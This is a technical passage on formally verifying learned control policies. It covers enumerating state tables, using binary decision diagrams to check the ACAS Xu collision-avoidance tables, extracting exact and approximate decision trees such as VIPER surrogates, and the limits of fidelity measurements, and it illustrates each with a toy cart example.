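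φ5 and φ7 would conflict if they applied to the same network. φ5 requires a strong right turn for certain nearby intruders, and φ7 forbids strong turns over a range of distances, angles and speeds that includes all of those cases. They are compatible because φ5 applies when no time is left until the loss of vertical separation, and φ7 when 100 seconds are left. The choice of network is thus part of the scope. Boniol and colleagues object that the Reluplex study checked its properties on only some of the 45 networks without a clear explanation. For φ7, at least, the words "large vertical separation" supply one.

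Amir and colleagues forbid driving forward into an obstacle only if at least one other direction is free. A robot that is blocked on every side therefore can't violate the requirement when it has no way out, but this also means that driving forward is allowed there even though turning on the spot would have been harmless.

An exception removes states from the scope. φ3 and φ4 leave out three networks, which are used when the previous advisory was COC and at least 60 seconds remain until the loss of vertical separation. The verbal descriptions of the two properties don't mention this, so anyone reading only the descriptions would overestimate what a pass covers. On the cart, the engineers could exempt (1,0) to let it move up to the obstacle. The remaining five states would then need two pairs of intervals instead of one: d = 0 at any speed, and d = 1 at speeds of 1 or 2. If the engineers also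 exempted (1,2), the policy would pass despite its fault, so they should justify each exception without relying on what the policy does.

### Allowing for sensor error

If the cart's sensor sometimes reads one cell too many, a check of the requirement on the true gap must cover every reading that a state in the scope can produce, which here means measured gaps from 0 to 2.

This adds three entries to the six. H at (2,1) and B at (2,2) are harmless, but A at (2,0) now fails because the true gap may be 1. The engineers have to change that entry even though the true gap will often be 2.

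Readings that are too low add no entries to this scope, since a true gap of 1 read as 0 is already covered. They can make the cart brake too early, but they can't hide a nearby obstacle. If the sensor could overestimate the gap by two cells, the scope would include all twelve entries. The cart could then never accelerate, so it would never move from a standstill.

Engineers should record whether a scope refers to true or measured values, so that nobody allows for measurement error twice or forgets it. Marzari and colleagues, for example, describe a typical scope as a neighbourhood around one state, with the sensor noise already included in the neighbourhood.

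The relational requirement, which forbids accelerating when v ≥ d, works better with this sensor. Because readings can be up to one cell too high, its scope grows to the nine entries where the measured gap is at most v + 1. Of these, only (1,2) fails. The entry A at (2,0) passes because a cart that accelerates from speed 0 with a true gap of 1 can still stop in time.

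## Reading out the complete mapping

If a deterministic, memoryless policy has a finite number of states, engineers can read out the whole mapping by querying the policy once for each state. The program is short:

```
for s in states:
    table[s] = policy(s)

for s in scope:
    if table[s] in forbidden:
        report(s)
```

Here `policy` is the complete function from state to executed action. For the cart, the first loop makes twelve queries. The second loop looks up the six entries with d ≤ 1, finds A at (1,2) and reports that state. To check only this requirement, the engineers could query just those six states, but a stored table lets them check later requirements without running the network again.

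The program runs the policy without analysing it, so it works for a network of any size or type and for hand-written code. If it runs on the cart's own hardware and software, it also records the actions that result after rounding. An empty report proves that the policy meets the requirement if the list of states is complete. The engineers can check this by counting, since four gaps times three speeds makes twelve states.

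### How many states a program can query

For policies with few inputs, enumeration is fast. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, trained two networks for a simplified version of the aircraft system ACAS Xu. Their table had 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft, for a total of 860,672 states. One processor core ran the smaller network on all of them in 0.384 seconds, or less than half a microsecond per state. The larger network took 0.866 seconds.

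Only 60 of these states fell within the scope of φ9, the property that requires a strong left turn, and querying them took two milliseconds with either network. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses a network's internal calculations, took 0.6 seconds for the small network and 171 seconds for the large one. ReluVal's task was harder, though, because it also covered all the values between the listed ones.

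Enumeration becomes impractical as variables are added. Ten variables with 40 levels each have 40¹⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁶. At one microsecond per query, a single processor would need over 300 years to check them all. A thousand processors would finish in about four months, but an eleventh variable with 40 levels would raise that to 13 years.

A narrow scope can still make the check feasible. If a requirement fixes five of the ten variables at one level each, 40⁵ (about 100 million) states remain, and a single processor can query them all in under two minutes.

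### Binary decision diagrams

A large table often repeats the same patterns. A binary decision diagram stores each repeated pattern only once and still represents the mapping exactly. It describes a yes-or-no function of bits, so the engineers first write the state in binary. For the cart, two bits give the gap (11 for 3, 10 for 2, 01 for 1, 00 for 0) and two give the speed (00, 01 or 10). The following diagram represents the function "the policy accelerates". Reading starts at node 1.

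| Node | Bit to read | If 0 | If 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High bit of the gap | Go to 2 | Go to 3 |
| 2 | Low bit of the gap | No | Go to 4 |
| 3 | High bit of the speed | Go to 5 | No |
| 4 | High bit of the speed | No | Go to 5 |
| 5 | Low bit of the speed | Yes | No |

At (1,2) the bits are 01 and 10, so the path runs through nodes 1, 2, 4 and 5 and ends at "yes". A full tree over four bits would need 15 nodes, but the diagram needs only five, partly because it skips the gap's low bit where that bit makes no difference. Gaps of 2 and 3 have the same actions, so node 1 leads straight to node 3. The diagram also merges identical parts, so nodes 3 and 4 both lead to node 5.

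The order of the bits affects the diagram's size. If the gap's low bit came before its high bit, the diagram would need six nodes instead of five. The difference can be enormous with more bits, and finding the best order is NP-complete, so programs search for a good one instead.

To check the cart's requirement, a program intersects this diagram with one for the scope. When the gap is at most 1, its high bit is 0, so the intersection keeps only the paths on which the bit at node 1 is 0. One of these paths, with the bits 01 and 10, leads to "yes", which is the violation at (1,2). If there were no violation, the intersection would always reduce to a single "no", because each function has exactly one fully reduced diagram for a fixed order of bits.

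The bit pattern 11 for the speed is unused, because the cart has no speed 3. The diagram above gives "no" for it. But if the engineers defined braking as "neither accelerate nor hold", the policy would seem to brake at speed 3, and a check for forbidden braking could report a state that doesn't exist. The scope should therefore exclude unused patterns.

### From the ACAS Xu tables to diagrams

Boniol and colleagues applied this method to the ACAS Xu tables, which are not learned. The tables' developers modelled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process and calculated the expected cost of each advisory by dynamic programming, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Building the diagrams requires only a list of states and the action for each, so the method works for any finite mapping, including one read out of a trained network.

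ACAS Xu has five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each table covers ten values of τ (the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation), twelve speeds for each aircraft, 41 distances, 39 directions and 39 headings, which makes 89,799,840 states per table. Boniol and colleagues numbered the values of each variable and wrote these numbers in binary, using four bits each for τ and the two speeds and six bits each for the other three variables, or 30 bits in total.

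They used Gray code, a way of writing numbers in binary so that neighbouring numbers differ in only one bit. Going from 3 to 4 changes three bits in ordinary binary (011 to 100) but only one in Gray code (010 to 110). Neighbouring encounters usually have the same advisory, so Gray code helps the diagram share parts.

The program encodes each state as a unique combination of 30 bit values. For each advisory, it joins all the states that receive that advisory into one diagram. The table for a previous strong right turn first produced 902,180 nodes. A program that reorders the bits reduced this by 46%, to 483,638. The new order puts the high bits of the distance and the two angles first and most of the bits for τ last.

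The researchers then tested whether every state belongs to exactly one of the five diagrams. Each pair had an empty intersection, so no state had two advisories, and the union of all five covered every state. They write the second result as the union being equal to "true", but only 8.4% of the roughly 1.07 billion 30-bit patterns represent states. The equation can therefore hold only if it ignores the unused patterns or some diagram includes them.

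Because the partition makes one diagram redundant, Boniol and colleagues dropped the largest and defined its advisory as the one that applies when none of the other four does. They combined the remaining four into a single diagram and converted it into C code, about 1.5 million lines for all five tables. They then compared the code with every table entry and found no differences.

Each table takes up 944 MB, and each compiled diagram takes up 1.8 to 2.8 MB. The diagrams are several hundred times smaller partly because the tables also hold the scores of all five advisories, at roughly two bytes per score. A plain list of final advisories would take up about 90 MB at one byte per state, or 34 MB at three bits. The diagrams are 12 to 19 times smaller than the three-bit list.

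The compression may also work less well for a learned policy. The advisories in the ACAS Xu tables form large, regular regions. A network with irregular boundaries between its actions would give the diagram fewer repeated parts to share, and if the policy has no regularity, the diagram can take more memory than the table. Building the diagram by reading out every state also takes as many queries as building the table, so this method can't handle the policy with 10¹⁶ states. For a few kinds of policy, such as networks whose weights take only two values, researchers have found ways to build the diagram directly from the network.

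### Ten failures in 46 checks

To check a property, Boniol and colleagues intersected three diagrams: the table's advisories, the property's scope, and the negation of the property's requirement. If the intersection is empty, every entry of the table is proven to satisfy the property. Otherwise, every state in the intersection is a counterexample. They checked nine of the ten Reluplex properties on all five tables, and φ8 only on the table for a previous weak left turn. Of the 46 checks, 36 passed and ten failed. Each column below gives the results for the table for one previous advisory: COC, weak left or right (WL, WR), or strong left or right (SL, SR).

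| Property | COC | WL | WR | SL | SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 and φ2 (each) | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| φ5 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| φ7 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| φ8 | – | Pass | – | – | – |
| φ3, φ4, φ6, φ9, φ10 (each) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The researchers looked up the counterexamples in the original tables and confirmed that all of them were real violations rather than conversion errors.

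Six of the ten failures are for the two score-based properties, φ1 and φ2, and the study doesn't explain how the researchers encoded them without scores. The two properties have the same scope and the same results on every table. This would happen if the researchers had replaced both with the same requirement on the final advisory, such as "advise COC", but the results alone can't confirm that they did.

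The other four failures concern φ5 and φ7. Boniol and colleagues write that several properties proved for the neural networks do not hold in the tables, and they ask whether the tables or the requirements should count as the correct description of the system. For φ5 and φ7, the two conflict less than this suggests, because Katz and colleagues wrote both properties for networks that run when the previous advisory was COC, and the COC table passes both. The failures are all in tables for other previous advisories, to which the original requirements did not apply. Katz and colleagues also proved only φ5, as their attempt at φ7 ran out of time.

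The results for φ8 are also consistent. Katz and colleagues found a counterexample in the network and noted that the network's advisory differed from the table's, and the table now passes. That leaves φ1 as the only clear candidate for a property that most networks satisfy and the tables violate, but its encoding is unknown.

When a table really does violate a requirement, either the table or the requirement could be wrong. Katz and colleagues found that 35 networks violated φ2 and judged this acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. A similar bias in the tables might explain why φ5, which requires a strong right turn, fails after a weak right turn. It can't explain why φ5 also fails after a strong right turn, since repeating that advisory would satisfy φ5. Aviation experts would have to examine the counterexamples to settle such cases,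 but the study doesn't list them.

The study also doesn't report the values of τ at which it applied each property. It must have restricted φ5, φ7 or both to certain values, because both pass on the COC and SL tables even though they conflict when applied at the same τ. φ5 has counterexamples in two other tables with the same grid, so an empty scope can't explain why both pass.

### Averaged scores

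A pass also depends on how the aircraft uses the table. Boniol and colleagues describe a system that looks up only the nearest entry and takes its advisory. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes an earlier version that allows for sensor error by considering several possible states. It weights their scores by how likely each state is, adds them up, and picks the advisory with the best total.

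This can produce a forbidden action even if every entry has a permitted one. Suppose the cart's sensors can't tell whether its state is (1,0) or (1,1), and each is equally likely:

| | Accelerate | Brake | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at (1,0) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Score at (1,1) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The best action is to hold in one state and brake in the other, and the requirement permits both. But accelerating has the highest average, so the cart accelerates towards the obstacle.

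The earlier version also adjusts the scores during flight. For example, after a strong turn it lowers the scores of COC and the weak turns so that the manoeuvre doesn't end too early. With several intruders, it combines the scores from all of them. A diagram of final advisories can't reproduce these calculations. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for several intruders and estimate that storing the lowest cost for each state would take about 15 more bits, which would make the diagrams much larger.

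### Comparing the networks with the tables

Boniol and colleagues also tested how often the public neural networks give the same advisory as the tables, using one network for each of the five tables. The networks agreed in 92% to 99% of states where the table advises COC, but in only 57% to 70% of states where it advises a turn. An overall average would hide this difference because the tables advise COC in a large share of states. A network that always advised COC would agree with the table in most states but never avoid a collision.

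These figures look much worse than the figures from the networks' developers. Julian and colleagues trained a single large network that differed from its table in about 2% of all states and reproduced 90% to 94% of the turn advisories. They then replaced it with 45 small networks, which run faster.

The networks and tables in the 2026 comparison almost certainly come from different versions of ACAS Xu. The table that Julian and colleagues used had 120 million states for all five previous advisories, while the five tables of 2026 have 449 million. The public networks belong to an early prototype and divide τ into nine values or intervals (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*), while the newer tables have ten. The standard that Boniol and colleagues cite for the tables' grid dates from December 2020, more than three years after Katz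 and colleagues published their checks of the networks.

Two other differences could lower the agreement. Julian and colleagues removed one penalty from the scores before training their later networks and added it back to the networks' output. If the public networks need the same correction, their raw output would disagree with the table even where the complete system would not. Each network also covers one value of τ while each table covers ten, and the study doesn't mention whether it compared each network only with the entries for its own value of τ.

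The 57% to 70% figures therefore don't measure how well a network can reproduce the table it learned from. They do show that a proof about these networks is little evidence about the current tables, and vice versa.

### The cost of a direct pass

Boniol and colleagues' own measurements show that checking the tables directly is feasible, although they call it "computationally prohibitive". On a desktop computer, a table lookup took 123 microseconds on average. At that rate, one pass over the nearly 90 million entries of a table takes about three hours, and all five tables take about 15. Those lookups were in random order, which is slow for a large table, so a program that reads the entries in sequence could be much faster.

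The researchers had already gone through every entry twice, once to build the diagrams and once to compare the tables with the C code. They could have checked every property during either pass.

The diagrams are more useful after the first pass, when engineers can check a new requirement by intersecting diagrams without rereading the tables. A lookup in the diagram took 0.45 microseconds on average, but the study doesn't report how long it took to build the diagrams or run the checks, so the time saved is unclear. Diagrams also handle whole sets of states at once, which helps with requirements about sequences of steps. For a step-wise check of a table this size, though, the short program at the start of this section is enough.

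### Exact decision trees

Engineers can't easily read a diagram with half a million nodes that each test one bit. A decision tree tests the variables themselves, with conditions such as v ≤ 0, and each leaf gives an action. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that converts the table of a memoryless controller into a decision tree without changing any of the controller's actions.

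The program keeps splitting the states into two groups until all states in each group have the same action. To choose a split, it calculates the entropy of each group, −Σ pᵤ log pᵤ, where pᵤ is the share of states with action u. The entropy is zero if the group has only one action and higher the more evenly the actions are mixed. The program picks the split with the lowest total entropy for the two groups.

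For the cart, the best first split is v ≤ 0. It separates four states (two A, two H) from eight (one A, five B, two H). With logarithms to base 2, the entropies are 1.00 and 1.30, a total of 2.30. Splitting at d ≤ 1 instead would give 3.04. Repeating the procedure produces this tree:

```
v = 0:   d ≤ 1: H     d ≥ 2: A
v ≥ 1:   d = 0: B
         d ≥ 1:   v = 1:   d = 1: B     d ≥ 2: H
                  v = 2:   d = 1: A     d ≥ 2: B
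```

The tree has six tests and seven leaves for twelve states. To check the requirement, a program finds each leaf labelled A and compares the conditions on the path to it with the scope. One of these leaves requires d ≥ 2, which is outside the scope. The other is reached only when d = 1 and v = 2, which is inside the scope, so it violates the requirement. The program has to examine two leaves instead of six entries.

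Larger examples can shrink much further. When each state is limited to one action, a heating controller for ten rooms has 26,244 states and an exact tree of 2,703 tests. The original controller allowed more than one action in some states, giving 52,488 state-action pairs. When Ashok and colleagues let their program choose among the allowed actions while building the tree, the tree needed only three tests. But that tree describes a new controller, so engineers can't use this method to check a particular trained policy.

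A small tree can also reveal mistakes that no requirement covers. The tree for a cruise-control system showed that the car slowed down when the car in front was far away, which led the researchers to a bug in their model of the system.

Some decision trees only approximate the policy they represent. When Julian and colleagues tried to compress the ACAS Xu table with trees, they limited the depth and stored average scores in the leaves. Trees of up to 100 MB still gave the wrong advisory in more than 6% of states. Checking such a tree doesn't prove anything about the table. Likewise, checking a tree trained to imitate a network doesn't prove anything about the network.

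### Between the grid points

Real distances and speeds rarely match the values in a table exactly. If the system always uses the nearest entry, the program can still cover every situation in the scope by checking all the entries those situations can lead to.

Jia and Rinard's count of 60 states for φ9 is probably too low. The scope covers directions from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, and the nearby grid values are −0.471, −0.314 and −0.157. A count of 60 is consistent with using only the last two, which are inside the scope. But a direction of −0.395 is also inside the scope, and its nearest grid value is −0.471. Including that value would raise the count to 90. The paper's formal definition of the check does cover the additional states.

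A network that receives the measurements directly can behave differently between the grid points. Suppose the cart measures its gap exactly, so that d can be 0.5, and at speed 1 the score for accelerating exceeds the highest other score by

1 − 4·|d − 0.5|.

The difference is −1 at d = 0 and at d = 1, so the cart doesn't accelerate at either grid point and the check passes. At d = 0.5 the difference is +1, and the cart accelerates at every gap between 0.25 and 0.75. A network needs only two hidden units to produce this formula.

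A finer grid would find this fault, but another network could have a narrower one that the finer grid misses. Checking grid points is enough only if engineers know how fast the scores can change. If the grid points are h apart, every point between them is within h/2 of a grid point. If the difference also changes by at most L per unit of d, the cart never accelerates as long as the difference is below −Lh/2 at every grid point. In the example, L is 4 and h is 1, so the difference would have to be below −2, but it is only −1.

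Engineers can also make the network behave like a table. Jia and Rinard round each measurement to the nearest grid value before it reaches the network. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, so a program can try each one on the system that will run the network. Rounding added about 2% to the running time.

Rounding may reduce performance somewhat. In simulations by Julian and colleagues, aircraft using the large network had near mid-air collisions in 1.27 of every 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.55 for aircraft using the table. The researchers think networks can do better because they vary smoothly between grid points, which rounding would prevent. The final set of 45 networks had only a small advantage, with a rate of 1.45 compared with 1.47 for an updated table.

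In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) used rounding to study whole encounters between aircraft. They point out that a proof for the rounded system doesn't show that the original is safe. Engineers who check a network with rounded inputs therefore have to deploy it with the same rounding.

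## Extracting an approximate decision tree

The exact tree for the cart came from a complete table. Engineers can't write out such a table for a policy with 10¹⁶ states, or for a network that takes continuous measurements. They can still collect a sample of states, record the policy's action in each, and train a decision tree to predict those actions. This tree is a surrogate, a simpler policy that imitates the original but may differ from it. Trees are popular surrogates because they are easy to check. Each leaf covers a box of states, with a lower and an upper limit for every variable, and gives one action for all of them.

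### Checking a tree leaf by leaf

This tree is a surrogate for the cart's policy:

```
d ≤ 1:   v = 0: H     v ≥ 1: B
d ≥ 2:   v = 0: A     v = 1: H     v = 2: B
```

As with the exact tree, a program compares every leaf that has a forbidden action with the scope. The two overlap only if their ranges overlap for every variable:

```
for leaf in leaves:
    if leaf.action in forbidden:
        overlap = True
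        for x in variables:
            low  = max(leaf.low[x],  scope.low[x])
            high = min(leaf.high[x], scope.high[x])
            if low > high:
                overlap = False
        if overlap:
            report(leaf)
```

The only leaf labelled A covers gaps of 2 and 3 at speed 0, while the scope covers gaps of 0 and 1. For the gap, `low` (2) is greater than `high` (1), so the boxes don't overlap and the tree passes.

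With L leaves and k variables, the program compares at most L × k pairs of ranges. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained trees with about 1,800 leaves and 50 input features for a team of simulated drones. Checking a requirement on such a tree takes at most about 90,000 comparisons, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second. The number of comparisons doesn't depend on how many states the boxes contain, so the method also works for continuous variables. König and colleagues note that the intersections are exact, so the check neither misses a state nor adds one.

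The program has to treat the edges of the boxes correctly. If a tree tests whether the gap is at most 1, a gap of exactly 1 belongs to one branch, and the other branch covers gaps greater than 1. A program that includes 1 in both branches can report a violation in a state that belongs to a harmless leaf.

False alarms can also arise when the tree's inputs depend on each other. Farooq and Iqbal's features include the distance to the nearest drone and the number of drones within radio range. A box can combine a nearest drone three cells away with no drones in range, although no real state does. A pass is still reliable, but engineers should confirm that a reported box contains a real state.

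Scopes that relate two variables need only a small change to the check. If the requirement forbids accelerating when v ≥ d, the program compares a leaf's highest speed with its smallest gap. The leaf labelled A has speed 0 and a gap of at least 2, so the tree passes this version too. If there are several such inequalities, the program solves a standard optimization problem called a linear program for each leaf, which computers can do quickly.

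Some trees also test the difference between two variables. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that trees needed these tests to match neural networks on Atari video games. A linear program can still check each leaf of such a tree, although the leaves are no longer boxes.

### How VIPER trains a surrogate

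Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a widely used method for turning a trained network into a tree. It needs the network's actions, its Q-values and a simulator, and it repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy several times and record the states it visits. In the first round this policy is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
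2. Label each recorded state with the action the network would take there.
3. Add these examples to a pool that holds the examples from all earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from the pool, choosing each state with a probability proportional to the gap between its best and worst Q-values.
5. Fit a new tree to this training set with CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree one split at a time.

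After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best in testing.

A tree that learned only from the network's runs would never see the states that its own mistakes lead to. Running the tree itself brings those states into the pool, where the network's labels show how to recover. An older method called DAgger already did this, but it gave every example the same weight. VIPER adds the weighting,

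w(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where the maximum and minimum run over all actions a. If the network outputs action probabilities instead of Q-values, VIPER uses their logarithms.

The weight is large in critical states, where the wrong action leads to a much worse outcome. In state (1,2), the cart's network gives accelerate a score of 0.6, brake 0.5 and hold −3, so the weight is 3.6. Suppose that in (1,0) it gives hold 0.8, accelerate 0.6 and brake 0, for a weight of 0.8. If both states appear equally often in the pool, VIPER draws (1,2) 4.5 times as often as (1,0). A small tree can't reproduce the network's action in every state, and the weighting steers its errors toward states where the choice hardly matters.

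The weights come from the network's estimates, which may be wrong. If the network had scored all three actions at (1,2) between 0.4 and 0.6, the weight would be at most 0.2, even though accelerating there causes a collision. The training set would then contain few examples of that state, and the tree might not reproduce the network's dangerous mistake there.

### A bound on performance

Bastani and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward the imitation loses. Let J be the cost of a policy, defined as the negative of its expected total reward over T steps. With high probability, and after enough rounds, at least one of the policies produced by the method satisfies

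J(imitation) ≤ J(network) + Tε + Õ(1).

Here ε is the lowest average loss that any policy of the permitted type achieves on the collected states, counting each disagreement with the network by its weight. The last term doesn't grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors.

The bound for DAgger multiplies Tε by the most reward that a single wrong action can lose. In the pole task, one wrong action can lose all later rewards, so this factor can be as large as T and the bound can grow with T². The bound with weighting grows only with T, as long as the imitation is accurate in the critical states.

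The proof requires a convex loss function, in which every local minimum is also a global minimum, and the loss for decision trees isn't convex. The proof therefore covers Q-DAgger, the more general method on which VIPER is based, but not VIPER itself, which is a heuristic.

Even where the theorem applies, it bounds total reward, not the number of states in which the two policies differ. Bastani and colleagues give an example in which a policy with many more wrong choices earns much more reward. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The best policy walks left and, one cell before the end, steps down to a prize worth T. A policy that always goes left makes a single wrong choice, but it walks past the prize and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right makes the wrong choice at almost every step but reaches a prize worth nearly T at the other end.

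A surrogate tree can collect as much reward as the network, or choose the same action in almost every state, and still differ from it in the one state where the requirement is violated.

### Results on Atari Pong

In the version of Atari Pong that Bastani and colleagues used, the tree takes seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle as input and outputs up, down or stay. The network and a VIPER tree with 769 nodes both reached the maximum score of 21 in all 50 test games. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459.

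In Kohler and colleagues' experiments on Atari Pong, however, trees of the same size performed about equally well with and without the weighting. They suggest this may be because their network's Q-values were poor estimates, because their trees could subtract variables, or because they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. The tenfold reduction may therefore depend on the details of the experiment.

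Bastani and colleagues also measured the robustness of the 769-node tree at five random states, meaning how far each state can move before the tree's action changes. For each leaf with a different action, a program finds the distance from the state to the nearest point in the leaf's box, and the shortest of these distances is the robustness. This took just under 2.9 seconds per state, compared with 36 to 40 seconds for the DAgger tree.

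For comparison, they trained a separate network and analysed it at the same five states with Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues had used for the aircraft networks. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. It also calculated the distance only to within 0.1, while the calculation for the tree was accurate to 0.00001.

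This tree was much faster to analyse than a network for the same game, but the comparison doesn't show that analysing a tree can replace analysing a network. The tree imitated a network that plays from screen images, while Reluplex analysed a different network with seven inputs, and the tree's robustness may differ from that of either network.

### A tree that passes for a policy that fails

The surrogate tree for the cart chooses the same action as the original policy in eleven of the twelve states. In the remaining state, (1,2), the policy accelerates and the tree brakes, so the tree passes the requirement that the policy fails.

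Test runs from (3,0) don't reveal the difference. The cart accelerates to (2,1), holds to reach (1,1), brakes to reach (1,0), and then stays there. The tree and the policy agree in all four states, so their runs and rewards are identical.

VIPER would miss the difference too if every run started at (3,0), because the pool would contain only these four states. Every tree that reproduces these four actions passes the requirement. The policy accelerates at (3,0) and holds at (1,0), and the two states differ only in the gap, so the tree must test the gap to separate them. The leaf labelled A therefore contains only gaps of at least 2, which are outside the scope. The tree would pass whatever the network did at (1,2), so passing is not evidence of what the network does there.

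Starting the runs in random states would add (1,2) to the pool, but a tree of limited size could still omit the fault. An exact tree for the cart needs seven leaves. A tree with five can match the policy in at most eleven states, and the surrogate above reaches this maximum by leaving out the A at (1,2). Representing an isolated fault takes extra leaves and adds little to overall agreement, so a small tree is likely to omit it.

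*Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2023) makes the same objection in general terms: nothing guarantees that an extracted tree is equivalent to its network.

The tree can also fail a check that the network would pass. Bastani and colleagues found a counterexample for a tree that played a simplified Pong, but the original network didn't have the same fault. These false alarms are easier to handle because engineers can run the network on the reported state and see what it does. Checking the tree can therefore help find violations in the network, but a pass proves nothing about the network.

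### Deploying the tree

The objection does not apply if engineers deploy the tree instead of the network, because the check is then done on the policy that runs. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended VIPER to teams of agents. They wanted to deploy the trees, so they judged the trees by their performance in the environment.

For the cart, replacing the policy with the tree happens to remove the fault, because the tree brakes at (1,2). Imitation can just as easily introduce a new violation, but the leaf-by-leaf check would find it.

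The main drawback is that the tree can perform worse than the network. Bastani and colleagues kept a pole upright for 200 steps using a tree with one test and two leaves. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, their tree needed 9,757 nodes and earned 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes trees of up to 1,024 leaves that mostly performed about as well as their networks. The tree did much better than the network in a lunar-landing task, but the trees for the half-cheetah and a two-legged walker scored far lower than their networks. Kohler and colleagues matched the network on the half-cheetah but also failed on the walker.

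The tree may also need different inputs than the network. The network that Bastani and colleagues imitated plays Pong from images, but the tree needs the positions and speeds of the ball and the paddle. Kohler and colleagues read such values from the game's memory. A robot would need a separate component to extract such values from its camera images, and a check of the tree wouldn't cover that component's mistakes.

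Trees have practical advantages besides being easy to check. Kohler and colleagues convert their trees into Python programs made of if-statements, which engineers can read and edit. These programs averaged 79 microseconds to choose an action, compared with 466 for the networks.

Smaller trees are easier to read. Milani and colleagues limit theirs to a depth of six, or at most 64 leaves. One of the drone trees has 1,800 leaves, too many to take in at once, so Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors read only the parts that lead to collision-prone leaves. These parts have 8 to 15 nodes.

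### Smaller and directly trained trees

Engineers who plan to deploy the tree itself may get a better one by optimizing it directly than by imitating a network. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) search for the tree with the highest expected reward. They describe the environment and all trees up to a given size as a system of equations and inequalities, and a solver looks for the best solution. Given enough time, the solver can prove that no better tree of that size exists.

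They compared their method with VIPER on 13 small problems, allowing at most eight leaves and two hours of computing. Their trees did better on eight problems, equally well on three and worse on two. In seven cases the solver proved that its tree was optimal. These are four of the results, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best policy of any size:

| Problem | States | VIPER | Direct search |
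|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation in three dimensions | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

On Frozen Lake, the best unrestricted policy often takes a route through the right side of the grid. A tree with eight leaves can't reproduce that route. VIPER still used some of its leaves to copy the unrestricted policy's actions on the right side, which its own tree never reached, so it had too few left to avoid the holes on the left. The direct search used its leaves for states that its own tree reached.

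The direct search needs a complete model of the environment, while VIPER needs only a simulator. The search also slows down as the number of states grows, which explains the poor result on tic-tac-toe. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that is orders of magnitude faster than the leading solver of this type. The method can also shrink an existing tree. For a problem with 1.5 million states, it removed 90% of a tree and lost only 1% of the optimal performance. The smaller tree is a different policy, so engineers have to check it again.

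Reinforcement learning can also train a tree directly, without a network to imitate. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduced SYMPOL, which adjusts a tree through many small corrections, much as training adjusts the weights of a network. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) points out that the method requires no change to the reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy that runs is the trained tree itself, so there is no gap between an original and a copy.

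Removing this gap doesn't make the policy safe. König and colleagues tested three VIPER trees and three SYMPOL trees as pole-balancing policies. They found actual runs in which two of the VIPER trees failed within 200 steps. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting positions, so a tester would need about 25 million random runs for a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once.

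### Measuring fidelity

If the network has to stay in use, engineers can measure the surrogate's fidelity, which is the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the network. Fidelity depends on how the engineers select the states. The cart's surrogate has a fidelity of 11/12, or about 92%, if all states count equally, but 100% over the states visited from (3,0).

If the engineers draw 10,000 states at random from a table and find no disagreement, they can be 95% confident that the two policies disagree in at most about 0.03% of the states, by the same calculation as for test runs without a failure. In a table with 90 million states, such as one of the ACAS Xu tables, that still allows about 27,000 disagreements.

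All of these could lie inside the scope of a requirement. In the aircraft table that Jia and Rinard used, the scope of φ9 contained 60 of 860,672 states. A random sample of 10,000 states would include on average 0.7 of them, so the engineers would learn almost nothing about φ9 from the measured fidelity. To lower the limit below one disagreement in 90 million states, they would need about 270 million random samples. Querying all 90 million states once would take fewer queries and give an exact table.

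Sampling only from the scope gives a more relevant figure, but then the surrogate is unnecessary. The engineers have to run the network on every sampled state anyway, so they can see directly whether it takes a forbidden action. If 10,000 states from the scope show no violation, the violation rate there is at most about 0.03% with 95% confidence. A surrogate that passes the check can't tighten this bound, because every violation by the network is also a disagreement with the surrogate.

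Surrogates are easier to justify for questions about whole runs, because existing tools can analyse a tree together with a model of the environment. Farooq and Iqbal tried this with five drones searching for three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. Trees that received the drones' raw observations agreed with the networks in 78.2% of cases. Trees that received 50 features designed by Farooq and Iqbal agreed in 97.9% of cases, measured on 20,000 held-out examples. They calculated a 0.3% chance of a collision for the trees, compared with 0.2% in simulations of the original networks.

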